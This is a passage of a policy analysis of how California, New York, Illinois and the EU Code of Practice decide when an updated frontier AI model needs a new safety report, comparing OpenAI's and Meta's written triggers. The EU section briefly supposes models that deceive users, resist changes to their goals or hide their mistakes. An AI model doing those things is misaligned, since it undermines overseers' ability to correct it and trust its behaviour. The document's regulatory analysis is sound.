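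A California court might use the definition as a fallback for a company with no test, or as a sign that retraining can count as a substantial modification. It is unlikely to use the definition to override a large developer's reasonable test. New York courts have even less reason to adopt it, since it comes from another state's law.

### New York's stricter wording and its power to make rules

New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's wording brings back some of what California dropped between July and September 2025. A sentence such as "we consider all relevant factors" arguably describes an approach to deciding when a model has been substantially modified, but it doesn't describe in detail how the company handles that decision. A company that publishes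 one framework for both states will have to meet the New York standard from 1 January 2027.

Cooley notes that the original RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, did not require a transparency report. The March 2026 amendments added both the reporting duty and the phrase "substantially modified". Because the phrase has little history in New York, judges there may look at its history in California. The same amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and removed a requirement for annual audits.

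The states differ most in who can clarify the phrase. New York's new office, DIGIT, may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act. It may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. Cooley calls this authority broad and points out that California's Office of Emergency Services has nothing similar. That office can issue regulations only to recognize federal incident reporting rules as equivalent to the state's own.

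DIGIT could use its power to define "substantially modified", or to list the factors every company's test must consider. A company might object that the act leaves the decision to developers and that a rule can't take it away. DIGIT could avoid that dispute by using its power over additional reporting to require, for example, a short notice of every change to a deployed model's weights, or a quarterly list of the updates a company judged insubstantial. Outsiders or regulators could then see how companies were applying their tests, even without a definition. The act doesn't direct DIGIT to do any of this and sets no deadline.

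### Similar phrases that mean other things

The laws use several phrases that sound like "substantially modified" but refer to other changes.

| Phrase | What changes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| "substantially modified version" | The model | The developer publishes a transparency report before or at deployment |
| "material modification" | A large developer's framework | The developer publishes the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days |
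| "material modifications" | An earlier foundation model | The compute counts toward the 10^26 threshold |
| "material change" (New York) | The facts in a large developer's disclosure statement | The developer files a new statement with DIGIT |

The disclosure statement is the easiest to confuse with the transparency report, because a change can trigger either duty. A privately held developer may have to refile its disclosure statement when a new owner takes a 5 percent stake, even if its models stay the same. It doesn't have to refile when its model's success rate at hacking doubles, though it may owe a transparency report. After a hearing, DIGIT itself can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file the statement, while the attorney general has to go to court over a missing transparency report.

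The rule on changing a framework affects updates more directly, because a company can rewrite its own test. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that California doesn't define "material modification" either. Replacing the test for new reports would presumably qualify, so the company would have to publish and justify the new test within 30 days. On a literal reading, a company could loosen its test on 1 March, ship an update without a report on 2 March and publish the looser test on 31 March. The attorney general could reply that the company had to comply with the framework it had published at the time. The state could also argue that "substantially modified" has a meaning that doesn't depend on the company's test.

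### Illinois

Illinois uses the same trigger. Its law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, doesn't define "substantially modified" in its list of terms. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to qualify, and it uses California's softer verb, "approaches".

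| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test | Each large developer | Each large developer | Each large developer |
| How the framework must describe it | How the developer "approaches" it | "In detail", how the developer "handles" it | How the developer "approaches" it |
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
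| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the engrossed bill sets no later date for transparency reports, but large developers don't need a framework until 2028. For a year, even the largest companies would have to publish reports on substantially modified models under Illinois law without having to write a test for Illinois of what counts as substantially modified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as delaying the reports until 2028 too. Morrison Foerster gives the 2028 date only for frameworks and audits, which fits the bill better. This one-year gap may not matter much, because these companies already need a test for California.

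The audits could matter more, because the bill requires an independent auditor to report each year on whether a large developer has substantially complied with "this Section", which contains both the test and the duty to publish transparency reports. An outsider with access to unredacted documents would therefore check whether the company had published the reports it owed after updates. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Morrison Foerster describes the audit more narrowly, as covering the framework requirements. Even on the broader reading, the auditor would have to apply the same undefined phrase, so it could tell whether a company had followed its test more easily than whether the test was strict enough.

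Illinois lawmakers also considered a rule for models modified by an outside company. Under it, the original developer would not have been responsible as the "frontier developer" of the modified version, and the outside company would have been the frontier developer if it met the definition itself. Senator Mary Edly-Allen used the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 21 May, to propose deleting the rule, and the engrossed bill doesn't contain it. Illinois therefore has no explicit rule for modified versions of other companies' models.

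A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, would lift some of its requirements for a frontier model if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any material difference, in capabilities or in risks of critical harm, from a model that it has already evaluated in a similar way. A court could apply that standard by asking what a reasonable developer should have expected, without relying on a test that the company wrote. A company that knew its update was much better at hacking therefore couldn't avoid the requirements by citing a lenient framework. The standard is also based on changes in capability and risk rather than the amount of training, which is closer to what a safety report is supposed to describe.

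## How AI companies decide that a model has been substantially modified

The state laws let each large developer decide how to test whether a model has been substantially modified, so an update's legal status depends first on what the developer has written in its framework. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California makes as it implements its law. For now the companies choose the level of detail themselves, and it varies a lot. OpenAI's rule for updating its reports covers only models subject to EU law. Meta lists several triggers but gives no numerical thresholds. Some companies used numerical thresholds a few years ago, before any law required a test.

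### The older voluntary tests

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares AI companies' voluntary safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, and nine of the twelve policies covered when or how often the company would test its models.

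Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had one of the most precise triggers. The company would do a full new assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met that standard after either a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements.

Effective compute is the number of training operations, adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same performance from half the operations, 10^26 operations with the new method count as 2×10^26 with the old one. A model trained with twice the operations and a method twice as efficient would reach the fourfold mark. Anthropic measured the six months of post-training improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to convert them into effective compute.

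Companies set different thresholds for new tests. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, called for them whenever effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, aimed for tests every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A model with five times the effective compute of its predecessor would have met the compute threshold at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Google DeepMind. These differences suggest that nobody had strong evidence for any particular figure.

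These triggers were easy to apply once a company had an estimate of effective compute, and an employee could point out that the company had missed one. But they only determined when to test a model, so a company could run the tests, find nothing alarming and publish nothing. California's law requires publication, so following an old testing trigger doesn't automatically satisfy it.

Companies have since moved away from the fixed multiples. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months. A regular schedule avoids arguments about whether an update is big enough to require a report, but a model can change a lot between reports.

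Anthropic also wrote a separate document for California, the Frontier Compliance Framework. When it introduced the framework, Anthropic said it would use it to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. A precise trigger in the voluntary policy therefore probably isn't enforceable under SB 53 unless the company repeats it in the compliance framework.

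### OpenAI's rule for updating reports

OpenAI similarly has two frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is its official framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice. The older Preparedness Framework remains in effect and covers practices that go beyond the legal requirements.

OpenAI records the results of its risk assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report and notes that California calls this a transparency report. It also publishes details in system cards or other reporting when it launches a model.

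The update rule comes next, and OpenAI limits it to models in the framework's scope that are "subject to the EU AI Act". For these models, it will update the report if it has good reason to think that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the systemic risks. This wording adapts the EU Code's own trigger. OpenAI gives three examples of when it might apply:

- further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities
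- the model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases risk
- a serious incident occurs

The main question is whether OpenAI's reasons for accepting the risk still hold, and a change in capabilities is only one sign that they may not. For example, if OpenAI accepted a model's biological risk because the model was bad at laboratory planning, a training run that made it good at planning would undermine that reasoning. If OpenAI had instead assumed that the model was an expert planner and relied entirely on filters, the same improvement would matter less, but a weaker filter would matter a great deal.

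Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the report was last updated, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model meets the EU Code's standard for "similarly safe or safer" models.

The comparison with the last update is helpful because it counts small monthly changes together. The exemption for an upcoming release is harder to justify, because customers may keep using the older model for months after its successor arrives, and a planned release can be delayed. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to the skipped update if the new model is late.

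Finally, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations to check whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. It might do this, for example, when it releases an updated model or has any reason to think that a model's risk profile has materially changed. Unlike the main rule, this passage isn't limited to EU models. The evaluations are optional, and the passage gives no standard for deciding when their results call for a new report.

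### Whether OpenAI's text meets California's requirement

OpenAI does not explain in the May 2026 text how it decides that a model is "substantially modified" for California's purposes. It says more generally that the framework is designed to meet the baseline requirements of frontier AI laws, including California's, and its announcement describes the framework as an explanation of how its practices align with those laws (OpenAI, 2026).

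The text can reasonably be defended. California requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" the question. The EU's compute threshold is lower than California's, so nearly any frontier model that OpenAI sells in Europe falls under the update rule. OpenAI treats the Model Report and the transparency report as the same document, so a rule for updating one could serve for the other. The lighter evaluations also show that OpenAI has some process for noticing changes in any covered model.

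OpenAI's update rule covers only models subject to EU law, a limit OpenAI wrote itself. If it released a frontier model only in the United States, its framework would contain no rule for deciding when an update needs a report. The optional evaluations don't replace such a rule, because a company also has to know which results would require a report.

California requires AI companies to explain how they update their frameworks and, in the same item, to describe their test for substantial modification. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) summarizes the item as covering both the criteria for revising the framework and "defining when models are" substantially modified. OpenAI's framework has a section on updating the framework, but that section doesn't address modified models. Under it, the legal team oversees revisions, senior bodies review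 material ones, and the company assesses the framework at least once a year.

The two reports also have different deadlines. The report California requires is due by deployment, while OpenAI promises to update its Model Report "as appropriate after completing a systemic risk assessment", with no date. An update could therefore satisfy OpenAI's rule but miss California's deadline.

The May 2026 text probably falls short of the duty to describe a test, though the verb "approaches" is weak enough that OpenAI could win in court. OpenAI could easily fix the flaw by removing the limit to EU models, stating that the rule also determines when a model is substantially modified, and promising the report by the time the new version goes live. New York will require large developers to describe their test "in detail" from January 2027, which gives OpenAI another reason to make these changes soon.

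### Meta's triggers

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is much more explicit. Meta calls its safety reports preparedness reports, and it promises to publish one for each release of a frontier model, including in these circumstances:

- Meta releases a model that it pre-trained from scratch.
- It significantly updates a released model with "a substantial increase in computing resources", or the model has crossed a relevant risk threshold.
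- It makes significant changes to a released model that materially increase its capabilities in the areas the framework covers, which are chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control.
- Meta considers a report appropriate for another reason, such as new regulation.

For the compute trigger, Meta compares the increase with all the compute used for the last version that had a published report. Suppose that version took 2×10^26 operations and Meta releases five updates, each adding 2×10^25. Each update adds 10 percent, but by the fifth the total increase is 50 percent. Meta therefore can't avoid this trigger by splitting a large update into small ones, provided that it treats some total increase as "substantial". It doesn't say what percentage would qualify.

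Because the baseline is a model's total compute, larger models can undergo more additional training before they need a report. An extra 5×10^25 operations is a 50 percent increase for a model that took 10^26, but only 10 percent for one that took 5×10^26. Both models could gain the same skill at writing malware from that training. The capability trigger is supposed to cover cases where the percentage increase in compute is too small to require a report.

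The capability trigger also covers changes that use almost no training compute. Meta's examples include code execution tools, biological analysis, software that lets a model act as an agent, and new kinds of input or output such as speech or robot control. If Meta gave a released model a browser that made it much better at breaking into networks, it would have to produce a report even though the weights hadn't changed. But the trigger has no stated baseline. Meta could compare the new version with the last one it reported on or with a more recent release. Only the first comparison would capture small gains that accumulated over several updates.

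A looser safeguard doesn't increase capabilities, so it wouldn't meet this trigger. Meta has a separate rule for updating an existing report when circumstances materially alter the earlier risk assessment. Its examples are a major incident and a move from closed to open release, which lets outsiders download the weights. Removing a biology filter would probably qualify too, if the assessment had relied on the filter.

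Meta leaves itself some freedom. The listed circumstances apply "as appropriate", and Meta publishes the report in a timely manner "in connection with the deployment", which is looser than California's deadline. Still, someone with access to Meta's test results could use these triggers to argue that Meta owed a report. That argument would be much harder to make from OpenAI's text for a model outside the EU.

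Meta also names its Director of Alignment and Risk as the official responsible for preparedness reports, under the supervision of the Chief AI Officer. The same two officials can approve deployments, so they may be under pressure to ship an update when they decide whether it needs a report. An internal governance team periodically reviews the company's risk management. OpenAI names the legal entities responsible for complying in the United States and the EU, but it doesn't name an official who decides whether a report needs an update.

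### Anthropic and the other large developers

Anthropic's post on its compliance framework lists the risks and procedures the framework covers, such as tiers for model capabilities, the protection of weights and the response to incidents, but doesn't explain when an update counts as a substantial modification. The post also describes Anthropic's proposal for a federal law that would require companies to update system cards "if models are substantially modified", but doesn't define the phrase.

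According to METR's comparison, the voluntary policies of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon addressed when to run tests as of December 2025. xAI's did not, although it relied more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most. This is weak evidence of how the four companies handle updates under California's law, which took effect a month later, because a testing schedule doesn't specify when to publish a safety report.

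The table below gives OpenAI's and Meta's written tests. The last column shows whether someone outside the company could tell if an update met the test.

| Test | What the company measures | Compared with | Who decides | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, EU models | Whether its reasons for accepting the risks still hold | The reasons in the current report | No official named | No, because the full report is confidential |
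| OpenAI, six-monthly decision | Material change in capabilities, with two other exemptions | The model at the last report update | No official named | Only roughly |
| OpenAI, "substantially modified" in California | No test given | None given | No official named | No |
| Meta, compute | "Substantial" increase in computing resources | Total for the last version with a published report | Director of Alignment and Risk | Only if Meta publishes its compute |
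| Meta, risk level | Whether the model has crossed a risk threshold | Fixed risk levels | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Only roughly |
| Meta, capabilities | Material increase in the areas the framework covers | Not stated | Director of Alignment and Risk | Only roughly |

### One update under each test

Suppose a company launches a model that took 2×10^26 operations to train and solves 50 percent of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, and publishes a full report. Over the next two months, it gives the model more reinforcement learning, which adds 2×10^25 operations, and the score rises to 60 percent. The tools and safeguards stay the same, and there has been no incident.

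Applying the older tests and the risk categories to this example requires two more assumptions. First, each doubling of effective compute normally adds 7.5 points on this benchmark, so a fourfold rise adds 15. A 10-point gain therefore corresponds to 4^(10/15), or about 2.5, times the effective compute. Second, the company puts a model in a higher risk category once it scores about 65 percent. Real risk categories depend on more than one score, but the example uses only one for simplicity.

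The last column of the next table shows what happens if the company repeats the update twice more without publishing a new report. Six months after launch, the model has used 2.6×10^26 operations and scores 80 percent.

| Test | After one update | After three updates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's old trigger, effective compute | No new assessment (2.5 times) | New assessment (16 times) |
| Anthropic's old trigger, elapsed time | No new assessment (two months) | New assessment (six months) |
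| Meta, compute | Probably no report (up 10 percent) | Unclear (up 30 percent) |
| Meta, risk level | No report (60 percent) | Report (80 percent) |
| Meta, capabilities | Probably a report | Report, unless Meta compares each version only with the previous one and considers 10 points immaterial |
| OpenAI, EU models | Depends on why it accepted the risk | Very likely an updated report |
| OpenAI, six-monthly decision | Not due yet | Due, and probably an updated report unless an exemption applies |
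| OpenAI, "substantially modified" in California | No stated answer | No stated answer |

After one update, only Meta's capability trigger points fairly clearly to a report. Meta's compute and risk-level triggers point against one, but meeting any one trigger is enough. Whether a report is required then depends on whether a 10-point gain is "material", which is unclear from Meta's text.

Measurement error makes that judgment harder. If the benchmark has 100 independent tasks, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 10-point gain could easily be partly luck. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error is about 2 points and the gain is almost certainly real. A company that wanted to avoid a report could cite the uncertainty in the smaller test instead of running more tasks before releasing the update, as a cautious company would.

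The result for effective compute depends heavily on the choice of input. The three updates increased the number of training operations by only 30 percent, far short of fourfold, but the model's score on this benchmark improved as much as an ordinary model's would with 16 times the compute. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a particular kind of task with relatively little compute, so a company that counts only operations can miss the kind of improvement that a report on hacking risk should cover.

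Elapsed time has the opposite weakness, since it would have required a new assessment after six months even if the score had stayed at 50 percent, but not after two months even if the score had jumped to 90 percent. A time limit works better as a backstop for changes the other tests miss, and OpenAI's six-monthly decision can serve as one for the models it covers.

Whether an update moves a model into a higher risk category depends heavily on where the model starts. In the example, a gain from 50 to 60 percent leaves the category unchanged, while a gain from 63 to 67 percent raises it. This makes sense if the company changes its safeguards at that point, but less sense for a public report that is supposed to describe the model's current abilities, since a model could improve for a long time within one category.

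OpenAI's test for EU models is the hardest for outsiders to predict, but it also best fits the purpose of a safety report. If OpenAI argued in the launch report that the model was safe because it solved only half the tasks, a new score of 60 percent would weaken the argument, and 80 percent would probably invalidate it. If OpenAI argued instead that monitoring would stop attackers even with a model that solved every task, neither score would weaken the argument much. The test works only if the company writes down in advance which results would change its mind. OpenAI commits to documenting foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold, so a regulator with the full report could compare those conditions with the new test results.

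### What outsiders can check

To check whether a company skipped a report, a member of the public would need to know which version the last report described, which version customers are using now, and how much the two differ. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied how far nine AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, make this possible. The study used only public documents and ordinary access to the companies' services.

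All nine providers gave version names or dates for their models. Five documented a way for customers to stay on one fixed version, and two published a central list showing which version each general model name currently referred to. Seven published numerical safety results, and six compared safety results across versions. But none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model being served was the one described in the safety documents.

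This is a problem for every test in the table above. Suppose a researcher measures a 10-point gain on a hacking benchmark between March and May. Without a reliable link to the safety report, the researcher can't tell whether the report covered the March version, an even weaker one, or the May version.

Outsiders can also have difficulty running the benchmark. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or banned competitive uses in ways that could discourage outside evaluation. Safeguards can also interfere with outside testing. Meta typically tests a version without safeguards to find out the worst the model can do, while an outsider normally gets the version with them, which may refuse the hacking tasks. The outsider's score could therefore stay flat while the company's internal score rises by 10 points. It could also rise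 because the company loosened a filter, even though the weights didn't change.

The study also scored providers on how much they disclosed about versions, changes and safety tests. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of a possible 37 points, and Meta scored lowest, with 8. Meta has the clearer written criteria for updates, which the score doesn't cover, but its limited disclosure makes its relatively specific promises hard for the public to verify. One researcher did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence, so small differences between companies may not mean much, but a gap of 15 points is large.

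Outsiders also need to know which test applied when the company made its decision, because companies revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (2026) collects every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, and each company's account of its changes, to measure undisclosed revisions. It points out that California and the EU both accept a snapshot of the revised document. Someone who reads only the current framework could therefore judge a March update by a test that the company adopted in June. OpenAI promises to record material changes and its reasons for them in a changelog within 30 days, which should help if the entries quote both the old and new wording.

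## When the EU Code requires an updated Model Report

In California and New York, whether a company owes a new report depends on how much it has changed its model, but under the EU's Code of Practice, it depends on whether the company's reasons for accepting the model's risks still hold. Those reasons can fail after a small change or none. For example, outside researchers might find a much better way to get dangerous help from a model that has been on sale for months.

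Measure 7.6 of the Code's safety chapter requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the model's systemic risks "has been materially undermined". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reproduces the official wording online in its *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Suppose a company accepts a model's hacking risk because the model solves only 30 percent of the tasks on a hard benchmark, and its report says this justification would fail at 45 percent. If an update raises the score to 32 percent, the justification still holds, and at 50 percent it clearly fails. At 43 percent the score is still under the limit, but most of the safety margin is gone. The company would probably have to update the report at that score too, because reasonable grounds to doubt the justification are enough to require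 an update, even without proof that the risk has become unacceptable.

### What counts as grounds for an update

The Code gives five examples of such grounds, and other grounds can count too. The simplest example is that a condition the company listed has been met, such as the 45 percent score. This is the nearest thing in the Code to a fixed threshold, but the company chooses it.

The example that covers most updates is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances. Capabilities are what the model can do. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as deceiving users or resisting attempts to change its goals. Affordances are what its setting lets it do, which depends on factors such as its tools, computing power and how closely people supervise it. Further training might make a model more likely to hide its mistakes without changing its test scores. A company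 that looked only at capabilities would miss this change in propensities.

The Code names further post-training, new tools and more computing power per answer as possible causes of such a change. A change that leaves the weights alone can clearly count as a modification under the Code, though it is unclear whether it can under state law. The Code doesn't mention filters in this example, but loosening a filter would undermine any justification that relied on it.

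The change still has to be material. The Code doesn't define that word, but it directs signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A large improvement in finding software bugs is therefore probably material, but one in writing poetry probably isn't.

The Code is less clear about cases where a model's capabilities change a lot but the company's argument never depended on them, for instance because it relied entirely on monitoring. Read literally, the Code makes a material change in capabilities a ground for an update by itself. The company could reply that its argument is as good as before. Updating the report anyway would be safer, and it needn't take long, because the Code lets companies reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

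The other three examples have little to do with further training:

- **Changed use.** The model's use, or the way companies build it into products, has changed or will change materially. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* argues that trusted access programs, in which a developer gives selected users special access, may materially change a model's biological risk. It finds that evaluations cover these programs less consistently than ordinary releases.
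- **Incidents.** A serious incident or a near miss has occurred, involving either this model or a similar one. An accident with one company's model can therefore oblige a competitor to update its own report.
- **Better evidence.** New research shows that the old tests were a poor guide to real behavior, or testing methods have improved materially. If a new technique raises an unchanged model's hacking score from 30 to 50 percent, the report is out of date.

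The state laws have no equivalent of this last example, since nobody has modified the model.

### From a quick test to a full assessment

A company could avoid updating its Model Report by not looking for reasons to, so the Code requires signatories to keep assessing a model for as long as it exists. They must run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which are quick, often automated tests that don't have to meet the Code's full standards. They must also monitor the model after release and take account of incidents.

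Each company chooses the trigger points for its quick tests, which it can define by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, thinking time or tools. The Code requires the company to describe and justify its choice in its Safety and Security Framework, the EU counterpart of a frontier AI framework.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, shows how specific the trigger points can be. A company using it would run quick tests after every doubling of effective compute and every phase of post-training. It would also run them before giving the model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it for significant internal operations. METR left a blank for the justification and didn't present the template as an ideal.

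If a quick test turns up something worrying, the company must broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out the full process, in which it identifies the model's systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The company must also carry out the full process before a model's first release, whenever there are grounds to update the report, and for each six-monthly update.

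In the hacking example, the company might run an automated test on a new checkpoint and see the score rise from 30 to 41 percent. For the full assessment, its testers would use a version with as few safeguards as possible, along with the best available tools and prompts, which might raise the score to 48 percent. That is above the company's own limit of 45 percent, so the company would need new safeguards or a new argument before releasing the checkpoint.

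A full assessment is slow. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, and companies must usually also bring in independent outside evaluators. If every update needed the full process, a company that releases updates monthly would spend nearly all its time between releases on testing. It can save time by retesting only the risks that may have changed, but it still has a strong incentive to decide that a quick test found nothing material.

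### Deadlines

| Event | What the company must do, and when |
|---|---|
| It releases a new model | Give the AI Office the report by the time of release |
| It makes a deliberate change that requires an update | Finish the full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change |
| Other grounds arise, such as an incident | Update the report "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of them |
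| Six months pass for one of its most capable models | Give the AI Office an updated report, unless an exception applies |
| It approves an updated report | Give the AI Office access within five business days |

The Code doesn't say how long a "reasonable amount of time" is, but it sets short deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company must normally tell the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The AI Office could hear about an incident long before the company has worked out what it means for the model's risks.

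Even for a deliberate change, the AI Office may receive the report after customers receive the update. The five-day period starts when the company "confirms" the report, meaning that it has given its internal approvals. A company that confirms a report on a Monday and releases the new version on Tuesday has until the following Monday to give the AI Office access. The 15-business-day extension for companies acting in good faith also applies to updated reports. If the extension starts when the five days end, the full document could arrive four weeks after approval.

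The company's interim report must include the justification for accepting the risks, so the AI Office can see the main argument early. Neither Measure 7.6 nor Measure 7.7, which covers delivery, requires the company to wait for the AI Office to approve the update.

Every updated report must have a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what the company changed and why. This would let the AI Office follow a model through a series of updates, which the public usually can't do. According to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. Any signatory may also write one report for several models if its risk assessment and safeguards for one can't be understood without the others.

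### The six-month rule

Signatories must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is "amongst their respective most capable models available on the market". Any update to the report seems to restart the six-month period. If a company releases a model on 15 January and updates its report on 10 April because of a new checkpoint, the next update would be due by 10 October.

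A company can skip the six-monthly update in any of three situations:

- The model's capabilities, propensities "and/or" affordances have not changed since the AI Office last received a report.
- The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every systemic risk the company has identified.

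The exception for unchanged models contains an "and/or" that, read literally, would let a company skip the update if the model's propensities had stayed the same, even if its capabilities had greatly increased. That can't be the intention, and METR's template replaces the phrase with "and".

This exception also omits the word "materially", which appears throughout the general rule. If a company makes five small changes in six months, none of them material, the general rule may never apply, but the company can't use this exception because the model has changed. Almost no model that a company actively works on will qualify, because its tools and computing resources count as affordances.

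The exception for an upcoming release covers a company that "will" release a new model within a month. Suppose the January model's updated report is due on 15 July and its successor will launch on 10 August. The company can skip the July update. After August, the January model may no longer be among the company's most capable, and it may then never get another six-monthly update, though millions of people might still use it. The general rule would still apply to it. If the launch slips to October, the exception probably never applied, since hoping to release the new model within a month is not enough. The July update would then be overdue.

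### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The exception for similarly safe models is the most complicated. Appendix 2.2 lets a company compare a model, or a new version of one, with a "safe reference model". Unless the reference model was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, it must have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its report. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable.

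The new version then has to meet three conditions for each risk. The company must not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The version must score no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, although the company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And the company must know of no other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could foreseeably materially increase the risk.

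Suppose the reference is a January version that scored 70 percent on general ability, 30 percent on hacking and 45 percent on biology. The company is considering four updates in April. It runs the benchmarks without filters.

| April version | General, hacking and biology scores | Is it similarly safe or safer? |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller, cheaper model with the same safeguards | 66, 27 and 42 percent | Yes, probably for every risk |
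| More reinforcement learning on programming | 71, 41 and 45 percent | Not for hacking, though possibly for biology |
| The same weights with a looser biology filter | 70, 30 and 45 percent | Not for biology, because of the weaker safeguard |
| The same weights, but able to run a customer's computers unsupervised for days | 70, 30 and 45 percent | Probably not for loss of control, because new kinds of accident are foreseeable |

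Only the smaller model would be exempt from the six-monthly update, because a version must qualify for the exception on every identified risk. The versions in the last two rows have the same benchmark scores as the January version, which shows why the Code doesn't rely on benchmarks alone.

Small gains are harder to judge. If an April version scores 31 percent on a hacking benchmark with 400 independent tasks, the one-point increase could easily be luck. But the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the true gain could also be as large as 7 points. The Code tells companies to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", so the uncertainty should count against the exemption. With 4,000 tasks, the company could rule out a gain of more than about 3 points, which would make its case for an exemption much stronger.

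A company might also try to release a series of versions, each about as safe as the one before, with the last much more dangerous than the first. The Code seems to prevent this. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a similarly safe model may have skipped parts of it, so the company should compare each new version with the last one it fully assessed.

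If a reference model later turns out to be less safe than the company thought, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped. Six months is a long time if the problem is serious, although the general rule could require an updated report sooner.

### The dispute over fixed dates

Industry opposed six-monthly reporting while experts were still drafting the Code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that six-monthly reports "are not risk-based" and would divert safety staff to writing redundant documents. It recommends updating Model Reports only after a major shift in a model's risk profile.

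The objection is partly justified, because a fixed date is the same for a model that has barely changed and one that has become far more dangerous, and the researchers who write reports are often the people who would otherwise be testing models. But the paper's objection was to a different requirement, that companies report every six months on whether their frameworks were adequate and whether they had followed them. Under the final Code, companies must assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if there is a particular reason. The six-month rule for Model Reports covers only the most capable models and has exceptions that are at least partly based on risk.

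The best argument for fixed dates is that they catch gradual change. If a company updates its report only after a major shift, someone first has to notice the shift, and a long series of small model updates may never include one. Risks can also grow without any decision by the company, for instance as customers build better software around the model. The European Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its template, support this approach. Under them, continuous assessment may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones "at regular intervals" and before key decisions.

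I think the drafters were right to keep the six-month rule, mainly because it limits the damage when a company misjudges what is material. The trade group CCIA Europe complained that the final Code remained overly prescriptive and went beyond the scope of the AI Act, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### How OpenAI rewrote the exceptions

OpenAI has signed the Code, but its public framework describes a weaker set of duties.

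| | The Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | The company provides an updated report unless an exception applies | OpenAI decides whether to update the report |
| Exception for unchanged models | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
| Exception for an upcoming release | The company "will" release a more capable model in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release one in less than a month |
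| Lighter-touch evaluations | Companies must run them at trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
| Incidents that can require an update | Serious incidents and near misses, including those of similar models | "A serious incident" |

The most important difference is in the exception for unchanged models. OpenAI makes this exception much easier to use by adding "materially" and leaving out propensities and affordances. Suppose OpenAI connects a model to customers' email and bank accounts without training it further. The Code's exception wouldn't apply, because the model's affordances have clearly changed, but OpenAI's might if the company decided that the model's capabilities were the same as before.

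OpenAI still counts small improvements together, but it would miss combined improvements that are too small to be material, and changes in how the model behaves or what it can access.

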